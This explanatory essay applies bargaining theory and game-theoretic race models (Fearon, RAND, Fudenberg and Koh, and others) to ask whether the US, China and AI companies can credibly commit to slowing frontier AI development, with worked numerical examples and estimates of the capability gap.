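# Commitment problems in AI arms races: can rivals still cooperate after declaring red lines?

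## What is a commitment problem, and what counts as a red line in AI?

A commitment problem arises when a deal that would benefit both sides fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it, and both know this. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments sometimes fight wars they would rather avoid. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence, where the United States and China, and a handful of companies inside each, are competing to build systems that can do most of the work people do. Several of the executives in charge think the competition is moving too fast for safety. A government or company in such a race can try declaring a red line, which is a stated limit with a warning that crossing it will bring a response.

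Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, a policy he calls pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. But the big companies kept investing heavily in stronger systems. Amodei had explained why at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. When the moderator told him that he could just slow down, he replied that adversaries abroad were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", according to *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*.

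The companies, then, seem to share a wish for a slower race, but it is less clear that governments do. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A government that prefers winning to any shared limit has no commitment problem, because it does not want a deal. If the standard theory of bargaining is right, probably fewer governments have this preference than claim to.

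### Why there is usually a deal

The theory starts from the puzzle of why governments go to war. War is expensive, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end should prefer to settle on similar terms and save the expense. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates this with two players who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), and neither should accept less. Any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight.

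These splits make up the bargaining range, which exists because fighting destroys $40 that the two sides could have shared. In general, let *p* be side A's chance of winning, and let *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> be the two sides' costs of fighting, as fractions of the prize. War is worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this range is the sum of the two costs.

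The width of the range does not depend on *p*. In this model, a side with a big lead gets better terms but can still gain from a deal, contrary to what people often suppose. If A would win four times in five, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to B, so both sides do better with any split that gives A between $60 and $100 than by fighting.

The result depends on three assumptions: there is some true probability of victory, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the two sides can divide the prize. Fearon considers none of them especially strong.

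The argument applies to AI even without a war, because the race itself is wasteful. Rivals duplicate spending, skip tests and increase the chance of a serious accident. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Someone who agrees should see a wider range of acceptable deals than someone who thinks the danger is slight. Unlike in the $100 example, part of the accident risk falls on people outside both countries, so a rival that ignores their losses will underestimate the value of a deal.

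### Why deals fail anyway

Fearon finds two good reasons why rational governments miss bargains that both would prefer to fighting. One is that governments have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose each player in the $100 example feels certain of winning. Each then values a fight at $80. Together they would need $160, so no split of $100 can satisfy both.

Rational players ought to realise that they cannot both be right, and they could share what they know, but each also wants good terms. If A accepted worse terms whenever B sounded fierce, every B would sound fierce, and A would learn nothing from it. Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence but could not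 use it to change Russian minds, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it.

This sort of problem can easily arise in AI. Satellites can find a data centre and show roughly how big it is, but not what software runs inside it or how good the latest unreleased model is.

The other reason is the commitment problem, which can prevent a deal even when both sides know everything. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face an open gunfight. Both would do better to agree to peace than to fight openly, but neither can trust the other to keep the agreement. Repeated dealings often sustain cooperation because a cheater can expect to be punished later, but here the victim would be dead and unable to punish anyone.

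The $100 example also covers this case. Suppose that whoever attacks by surprise wins three times in four. A surprise attack is then worth $55 ($75 less the $20 cost), so each side needs more than $55 to prefer peace, and there is only $100 to divide. Both sides can see that an even split would give them $50 each, compared with $30 from an open fight, but neither can credibly promise to keep to it, because each would gain $5 by attacking first.

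Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages this large have caused many wars by themselves. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he did not find them reasoning this way. He thought such advantages mostly narrow the bargaining range and worsen other problems, and he gave more weight to expected shifts in power, the source of preventive war. This doubt doesn't undermine his central point that the distrust comes from the situation and would exist even if both sides understood each other perfectly.

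Fearon treats a prize that nobody can divide, such as a throne, as a possible third explanation for war, though a weaker one, since rivals can pay each other off, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, he notes, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that a bargaining range exists even when the issue is indivisible, which makes this case a commitment problem as well. Two claimants could agree to toss a coin for the crown, but the loser would still have an army and could fight instead of accepting the result.

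This matters because people often talk about AI as a prize that rivals can't share. Alberto quotes Trump in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". If Powell is right, that belief does not rule out a deal, but the hard question is whether anyone would honour one.

### Threats, promises and the fear of a final winner

A threat is a statement that the speaker will do harm if the other side does, or fails to do, a particular thing. A promise commits the speaker to act or to hold back. Either is credible when others expect the speaker to carry it out. An assurance is a promise that a rival who complies with a demand will not suffer harm anyway.

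Assurances get less attention than threats, and they deserve more. A government that expects an attack on its data centres whether or not it stops training has no reason to stop. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Karl Mueller lists reassurance and reward, for example through openness or shared technology, alongside defence and retaliation as ways to avert attacks on AI projects. In the same collection, Miles Brundage distinguishes a threat to enforce a defined safety standard from a pre-emptive strike, which he thinks becomes more likely partly because no such standard exists. A rival can meet a defined standard, but it is much harder to know what would satisfy an attacker who objects that the rival is getting too good at AI.

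The most serious fear in this debate is that one side will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. If AI can give one side such a lead, the gunslinger story fits fairly well, because nobody could punish the winner for breaking an earlier promise.

Fearon is sceptical in his chapter in the same collection. North Korea has a tiny economy and a small population compared with its adversaries, but its nuclear weapons still make it quite secure against invasion. AI could remove such protection only by making possible a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would require thousands of steps to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defence would have to stop smuggled bombs as well as missiles.

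If he is right, the loser of an AI race between nuclear powers keeps a terrible means of retaliation, and the gunslinger story is too bleak for the United States and China. The argument seems strong for conquest and coercion over vital interests, but the winner could still gain a good deal short of that. Leaders also act on what they believe, as Mueller points out, so a president who wrongly expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage next year may still be tempted to attack this year.

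### Three kinds of red line

The phrase "red line" covers limits that work quite differently, depending on whom they bind.

Some red lines bind a rival. In late July 2026, less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot released its model Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese firms were illicitly training their models on the outputs of American ones, known as distillation. It hinted at sanctions and at a ban on American companies using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. This has the parts of a red line, a forbidden act and a response, though both were rather vague. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Amodei supports, also limit a rival, but they work by withholding the chips and do not depend on the rival choosing to comply.

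A developer or a state can also draw a line for itself. Anthropic has committed, whatever its competitors do, to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, so they can check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and report incidents. The response to a breach is exposure, which may or may not hurt the company. OpenAI said it would do the same. This kind of line doesn't require a rival to do anything, so it needs no threat, but the company that drew it can usually change it.

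Other limits are shared by both sides. Amodei proposes that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that their governments then attempt something similar with authoritarian states. The commitment problem is most severe for shared limits, since each party gives something up in exchange for the other's restraint. Companies are in a better position than countries because Anthropic and OpenAI have a government above them that could enforce an agreement, while Washington and Beijing do not. Amodei wants governments to require other developers to match his company's commitment. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September lets the two governments talk but doesn't restrict what either can do.

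### Who is racing, and how far apart are they?

Alberto judges that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier, with Google DeepMind and xAI among those trying to catch up. The main Chinese developers include Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and @IT reports that Beijing supports all four, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. So companies are competing with each other within a race between states, and they do not always want what their governments want.

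People disagree about how far apart the two countries are in AI. Trump said in September that "we're leading by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", but he didn't say by what measure.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail closed models by about three months. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general capability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

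Other estimates of the lag are similar. The research group Epoch AI has put the average at three months on its own index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Estimates of how far open models lag range from three months to a year and a half, partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The kind of task also matters. Kimi K3 came third on a well-known coding benchmark and tenth on an index of practical work by AI agents.

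A lag in months is also an odd measure, because it can grow when neither model changes. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although both models were the same. The lag also measures how long ago the leader passed a certain point, not how far ahead it is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index. That matched an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was already at 60.

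Not all open-weight models are Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, further back than Kimi. Downloading a model is easier than running it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on 64 or more specialised chips. A country might match its rival's best model but be able to run far fewer copies, a gap that none of these scores would measure.

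The evidence from released models favours a gap of months rather than Trump's figure of a year or more. The largest unknown is what the companies have not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If American companies hold back more than Chinese ones, the true lead is longer than Raschka's figure.

That uncertainty complicates the bargaining. An American negotiator who believes in a lead of a year and a half will demand large concessions for slowing down, which a Chinese negotiator who believes in three months will refuse to make. Moonshot's engineers can read the published scores of Anthropic's models as easily as Raschka can, so to convince them of a longer lead, Anthropic would have to show them some of the work that gives it the lead.

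## When is it rational to race towards a danger that both sides fear?

Two rivals can agree that a race may end in disaster for both and still each have good reason to run it. Researchers have built several small models to find out when this happens. The results depend mainly on how much better winning is than losing and how bad the shared disaster would be.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this line of work. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses how much precaution to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precaution slows a team down, and the team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. A winner that took precautions of 0.7 has a 70% chance of building a safe AI and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, a disaster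 is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe AI is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

If no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself, each will take precautions of μ/*en*, up to the maximum of 1. Here μ is the gap in skill between the weakest possible team and the strongest, *e* is the enmity between teams, and *n* is the number of teams. Suppose μ is 1, so that dropping every precaution gives a team as much advantage as the whole gap in skill, and enmity is at its maximum of 1. Two teams will then each take half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity is only 0.5, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

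Oddly, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when two bitter enemies can see each other's skill, because a leader who sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team chooses only once and that a disaster is no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Their model doesn't fit teams that fear extinction more than such a defeat.

### The RAND model

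*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, models the race as a single choice by each of two countries. Each either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting risk. The first to get artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller payoff, *B*. Countries moving at the same pace have an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives, which covers accidents, misuse and war.

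If the rival holds back, a country that accelerates raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second, so accelerating has an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and a cost of *c*. When the gain is larger than the cost, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

Let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.2. The gain from racing against a rival that holds back is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. The payoffs for a small and a larger shared cost are as follows.

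| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| One races alone | 74 to the racer, 26 to the other | 58 to the racer, 10 to the other |
| Both race | 50 each | 34 each |

Each figure is an average of the payoffs for coming first and second, weighted by the chance of each. For example, when *c* is 10, a country that races alone has an 80% chance of getting 100 and a 20% chance of getting 20. That averages 84, and subtracting the cost of 10 leaves 74.

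When *c* is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (74 instead of 60) or races (50 instead of 26), yet both would prefer mutual restraint, at 60 each, to mutual racing, at 50 each. When *c* is 26, the game is a coordination game. A country whose rival holds back gets 60 by holding back too and only 58 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable.

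A promise of restraint is easier to believe in the coordination game, because breaking it would leave a country 2 worse off instead of 14 better off. But holding back leaves a country only 2 better off than racing if its rival also holds back, and 24 worse off if the rival races, so it should hold back only if it is more than 92% sure that the rival will too (24 divided by 26). In general, the confidence it needs is 24/*c*, which falls to 50% when *c* is 48 and to 10% when *c* is 240. A danger just large enough to turn the race into a coordination game will therefore probably not change what either country does.

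At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). His answer doesn't settle which game the companies are in, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. It would be more useful to know whether he would keep going if everyone else had stopped.

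### Why racing is the best reply to a racer

In both columns of the table, a country should race if its rival does. Racing raises its payoff by 24, from 26 to 50 when *c* is 10 and from 10 to 34 when *c* is 26. The gain is the same because the rival's decision to race already imposes the shared cost on both countries, so racing too only changes the country's chance of coming first, from 20% to 50%.

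*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe ruins both sides, whoever causes it. A bigger catastrophe therefore makes deploying AGI a worse bet for everyone but gives neither side a reason to wait. As the stakes rise, rational rivals deploy at an expected loss under a wider range of conditions, which Tan calls the suicide region. Tan expects that "warning shots", disasters short of extinction, would not deter them either, because the prize for winning would remain intact.

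Tan contrasts this result with RAND's because Abraham and colleagues study countries deciding whether to race, while Tan's model covers rivals already racing. The two analyses seem closer than that suggests, since in RAND's payoffs too the danger makes no difference to a country whose rival is sure to race. Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion by treating the rival's acceleration as the default, which a negotiated limit would try to change. Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, or sharing the prize with the loser.

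The cancellation also depends on a second racer adding nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that future work could change. In the example, if the second racer added more than 24 to the shared harm, holding back would be the best response even to a rival that races. Two hurried projects create two chances of an accident, unless the first to succeed stops the other from finishing.

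The answer also depends on what restraint means. In the RAND model, somebody always builds AGI, and restraint only makes the builder more careful. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a deal under which nobody builds superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If both sides keep the deal, the status quo continues. A country that builds while its rival pauses will either win or cause doom, so cheating is better than keeping the deal only when the probability of doom is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the badness of doom. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

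That formula leaves out how bad losing would be, because a country cannot lose if its rival has really stopped. So fear of China, or of America, is a reason to race only for someone who doubts that the other side will stop. This is a good argument for preferring a halt to a slowdown, provided that each side can verify that the other has halted. One reader of the post objected that leaders may value winning far more than the post assumes, since a safe superintelligence might spare them from ageing and death.

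### Repeated choices and a race that can end

Countries choose their pace repeatedly as budgets and models change. The fear of later punishment can therefore sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, if the players care enough about the future and do not know which round will be the last. If they do know, cooperation fails from the start. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both will cheat then. That means they have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

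An AGI race has no fixed last round, but it can end at any moment. Abraham and colleagues therefore let *p* be the probability that a round passes without AGI. In such a round the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI: *C* each if both hold back, *D* each if both race, and *F* for a country that races alone. Suppose that both follow a "grim trigger" strategy, holding back until somebody races and then racing for ever. After cancelling the terms that appear on both sides, RAND's condition for restraint to last is

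*c* + [*p*/(1 − *p*)](*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is what a cheat gives up. Cheating starts a race that will last until AGI arrives, so the cheat will eventually bear the shared cost *c*. It also loses the better interim returns of mutual restraint, *C* − *D*, in every round before AGI. The expected number of those rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*). The right side is what the cheat gains. The head start is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), as before, but it lasts for one round and helps only if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI does not arrive then, the cheat still gets one round of extra interim returns, *F* − *D*.

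If we ignore the interim returns and set *c* at 10 in the example, restraint lasts if 10 is greater than 24(1 − *p*), which means that *p* must exceed about 0.58. With the same numbers, the countries faced a prisoner's dilemma when they chose only once, so it is the threat of future racing that sustains restraint here. The threat is believable because once one country races, the other does best to race too.

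But it works only while another round is likely enough. A round is best understood as the time a rival needs to notice cheating and respond. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within a year and a response takes a year, *p* is 0.5 and restraint fails. If a response takes six months, *p* is about 0.71 and restraint holds. The threat is weakest when AGI seems imminent, since a country that expects to win before its rival can react need not fear punishment. RAND's model keeps *p* constant. If both sides instead expect *p* to fall as the technology matures, they can foresee when restraint will fail, and the deal may unravel well before then, as it does when players know which round is last.

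Repetition may even do harm if punishment includes force. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2026) starts from a one-shot game between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. In this model, repeated play makes the competition worse, and so does the option of a pre-emptive strike. Conditions for cooperation could appear only when Root includes existential risks that build up over time.

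### Keeping pace with safety

In RAND's model, each country chooses between two speeds, and the danger depends on whether any country chose the faster one. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed from zero to one at any moment. The capability frontier is the level of whichever firm is ahead. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is below the firms' maximum. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits may strike. The hazard never falls, and may grow, as the frontier moves further above the threshold. Firms that both start at the threshold can pace, which means advancing at speed *g*.

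Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, and the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.

When the hazard is below 0.5, racing is the only equilibrium. Both firms' profits grow faster by 0.5 when they race together than when they pace together, and the danger is too small to outweigh that gain. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms would rather pace together, but a firm whose rival is sure to race will race too. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless is not. A firm that is slightly ahead then gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never will, because the danger it avoids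 outweighs the growth it gives up.

In the middle region, very small incentives can sustain a race. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the hazard rises with distance, and a firm on the safety threshold has a small lead over a rival that never slows. The firm earns 0.3448 per unit of its current profit if it races at once, and 0.3396 if it first keeps to the threshold until the rival catches up. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing towards an outcome that both like less than pacing.

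*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses an evolutionary model of a repeated race as a benchmark for the behaviour of AI systems. The model produces a similar pattern. When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, the most common strategy is to always be unsafe. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, it is to start safe and then copy the opponent.

Faster safety research favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a firm that keeps pace with safety then gives up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. At a constant hazard of 0.45, only racing lasts when *g* is 0.5, but racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium when *g* is 0.8. Delay makes restraint harder, so two firms that could have paced from the start may later be unable to. If the frontier is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up takes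 so long and is so dangerous that even firms following the pacing strategy will race.

The threat of future racing is more powerful here than in the RAND model. As long as the hazard stays below the upper cutoff, the threat can sustain permanent pacing whenever both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, with no further condition like RAND's minimum for *p*. This is because each firm sees the other's actions immediately, so a firm that cheats never gets a head start, and because neither firm can win the race outright, so the victim can always retaliate.

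### Hidden models

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that firms see each other's progress immediately. In this version, a model stays inside the company for a fixed time *L*, and rivals learn of it only when it is deployed. A firm that cheats can race undetected for that whole time, which gives it a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) that its rival cannot close. If *g* is one half, six months of hidden racing gives a lead equal to three months of development at full speed.

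In the middle region, pacing then survives only if the lag is short enough. With the profits used above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.09 of the model's units of time when the hazard is 0.6, 0.27 when it is 0.75, and 0.61 when it is 0.9. So firms that see a greater danger can tolerate more secrecy. The units don't translate into months, but the comparison shows why outside evaluators inside AI companies, of the kind that Anthropic has committed to, could help companies slow down by shortening the time during which a rival has to guess.

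This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made the race more dangerous. But in their model, teams learn how skilled their rivals are, which gives them a reason to hurry if a rival is close behind. Each team also chooses only once, so it can't react to cheating. A team has a reason to wait if it knows that its rival has kept its word and that it would soon detect any cheating.

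In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh examine trust as well as transparency. In their model, each firm decides when to stop permanently, learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and thinks the rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low, while two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if it is high. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping at once and racing to ruin are both possible, and faster detection can backfire at first. A firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Detection has to become faster still before stopping is safe again.

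### From firms to states

These two papers model profit-maximising firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Some of the logic carries over directly to states. The danger comes mainly from whoever is ahead, each side has a reason to cheat when progress is hidden, and the leader can reduce the risk most by slowing down.

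The model's payoffs fit governments less well than firms. Two firms both gain when they both improve, because their products get better. Governments that care mainly about relative strength gain little from advancing together, so β is almost as large as α. The lower cutoff then falls almost to zero while the upper one stays the same. Pacing becomes possible at nearly any level of danger, but so does a race that neither side wants. Military rivalry therefore makes a deal more valuable but no easier to reach.

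Governments should also care about more than lost profits if a disaster kills their citizens, and Fudenberg and Koh note that counting such losses would make pacing easier to support. But if a state believes the race has a finish, after which the loser can no longer retaliate, RAND's condition is the better guide. Fearon's doubts about decisive strategic advantage are therefore important, because if the loser keeps its nuclear weapons and can go on developing AI, the threat of future racing keeps much of its deterrent effect.

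### Four kinds of race

The models so far mostly treat the rivals as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one to be ahead. Most of them are at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and two work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Each of two states chooses to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states *C*, which can be much greater than 1. (This *C* has nothing to do with RAND's interim return.)

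The model has four regions. Both states pause in Safe Harmony, and both race in Preemption. In Trust, each state will pause if it expects the other to, as in RAND's coordination game. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

For equal rivals the formulas give these boundaries, where σ measures how loosely capability determines the winner.

| | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
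|---|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 1.6 | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* above 8.9 |
| *W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 5.9 | *C* above 5.9 |
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 | *C* below 0.8 | *C* from 0.8 to 2.2 | *C* above 2.2 |

A race moves from left to right across the table when the catastrophe is more frightening, the prize for winning is smaller, or there is more uncertainty about whether a sprint would succeed.

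A gap between the rivals can turn Trust into Subversion. In the first row with *C* at 3, equal rivals are in Trust. If one of them instead has a lead of 0.3, twice the boost that a state gets from racing, it prefers to pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%.

Aditya Sinha, in an opinion piece for The New Indian Express, applies this to the essay in which Amodei asks American companies to slow down while export controls hold China back. Sinha calls the essay "a Subversion document" and points out that in the model a laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. That is correct, and a wider lead even raises the level of fear at which the laggard would pause. But the model also provides a good argument for Amodei's policy. If the lead doubles to 0.6, the laggard still races, but its chance of winning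 falls from 18% to about 1%, so the leader can be careful and largely ignore what the laggard does.

Both arguments depend on a strange feature of the model, that a state can pause and still win. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely. If only the leader pauses and its advantage is 0.3, it still has an 82% chance of winning. Pausing in the model is therefore closer to careful development than to a moratorium. A state that really stopped would soon lose its lead, and would be much less willing to stop alone.

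Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising, and that the world may therefore be closer to a stable moratorium than people assume. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments set up after the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. These are good evidence of public concern but weak evidence of *C*, the cost as the leaders of the two governments see it. In September 2026, within three days of Amodei's essay, Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax". If he meant it, his *C* is close to zero, and his remark that whoever wins AI wins implies that *W* is at its maximum, as Sinha notes.

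### What the models take for granted

Nearly all these models have two players, each acting as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that countries steer their companies, and Roussel and colleagues admit that a government facing an election every few years may prefer short-term gains to the national interest. In the United States, several companies are racing one another as well as China. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that spreading the same resources over more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A president who wanted to slow down would therefore have to restrain domestic rivals before offering Beijing anything, a problem that two-player models omit.

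The models built around a finish line also assume a single prize that both sides want. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Abraham and colleagues themselves mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, America may be wrong to assume that China is racing for the same prize, and by speeding up it could give China a reason to do so.

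The value of coming second is just as uncertain. If a follower can copy the leader within months, *B* may be close to *A*. If *B* rises from 20 to 70 in the RAND example, the gain from racing falls from 24 to 9, and the prisoner's dilemma at *c* = 10 becomes a coordination game. The short lag of open-weight models behind closed ones suggests that *B* has been fairly high so far. That might change if AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly enough for a small lead to grow.

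The assumption I would expect to fail first is missing from none of the simpler models: both sides agree about the danger.

 

In the RAND model, both countries must assign the same value to *c*. Suppose instead that one government puts it at 10 and the other at 26. The less worried government will race whatever the other does. The more worried one can work this out, and its best reply is to race too, however much it fears the danger. By their own estimates, they end up with 50 and 34, when each could have had 60.

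The two governments are also likely to disagree about who is ahead, because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Sarah Kreps argues in "Racing Toward Clarity" (in Kreps and colleagues) that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. Roussel and colleagues conjecture the opposite, that a moratorium would be stable under more conditions if the rivals were less certain about the gap between them. Their guess agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 result, but it holds only for rivals who don't respond to uncertainty by assuming the worst.

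## Why does an expected shift in power make promises hard to believe?

Two rivals can agree about the danger and about who is ahead, and still fail to reach a deal because they expect the balance of power between them to change. The rising side would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining side would like to accept. But according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both know the promise will be worthless once the rising side is dominant. The declining side may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Force or sabotage with this motive is called preventive action.

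### Fearon's condition

In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 in each of infinitely many periods. Each period, the rising state demands a share, and the declining state either accepts or goes to war. Whoever wins a war sets the division from then on. The rising state would win a war with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> in the first period and with a higher probability, *p*<sub>2</sub>, in any later period. Both states know these probabilities, and each knows what the other wants.

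War lowers the declining state's payoff by a one-time amount *c*. (In the RAND model, *c* stood for a shared danger instead.) A payoff next period is worth a fraction *d* of the same payoff now, so a prize of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − *d*) in total, or 10 if *d* is 0.9.

The argument works backwards from the second period. If the declining state fights then, it can expect (1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − *d*) − *c*. The rising state will leave it only that much, by demanding a share of *p*<sub>2</sub> + *c*(1 − *d*) in every period. A promise to demand less would not be credible, because by then the declining state would accept the larger demand rather than fight.

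In the first period, the most that the rising state can do to buy peace is to give up the whole of that period's prize, which is worth 1. The declining state therefore compares

war now: (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − *d*) − *c*

with peace: 1 + *d*[(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − *d*) − *c*].

Multiplying both by 1 − *d* and cancelling shows that it does better to attack when

*dp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − *d*)².

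Let *d* be 0.9, *p*<sub>1</sub> be 0.3 and *c* be 5. The right side is then 0.05.

| | *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.35 | *p*<sub>2</sub> = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| *dp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| Declining side's share from the second period | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Value of peace to the declining side | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| Value of war now to the declining side | 2.00 | 2.00 |

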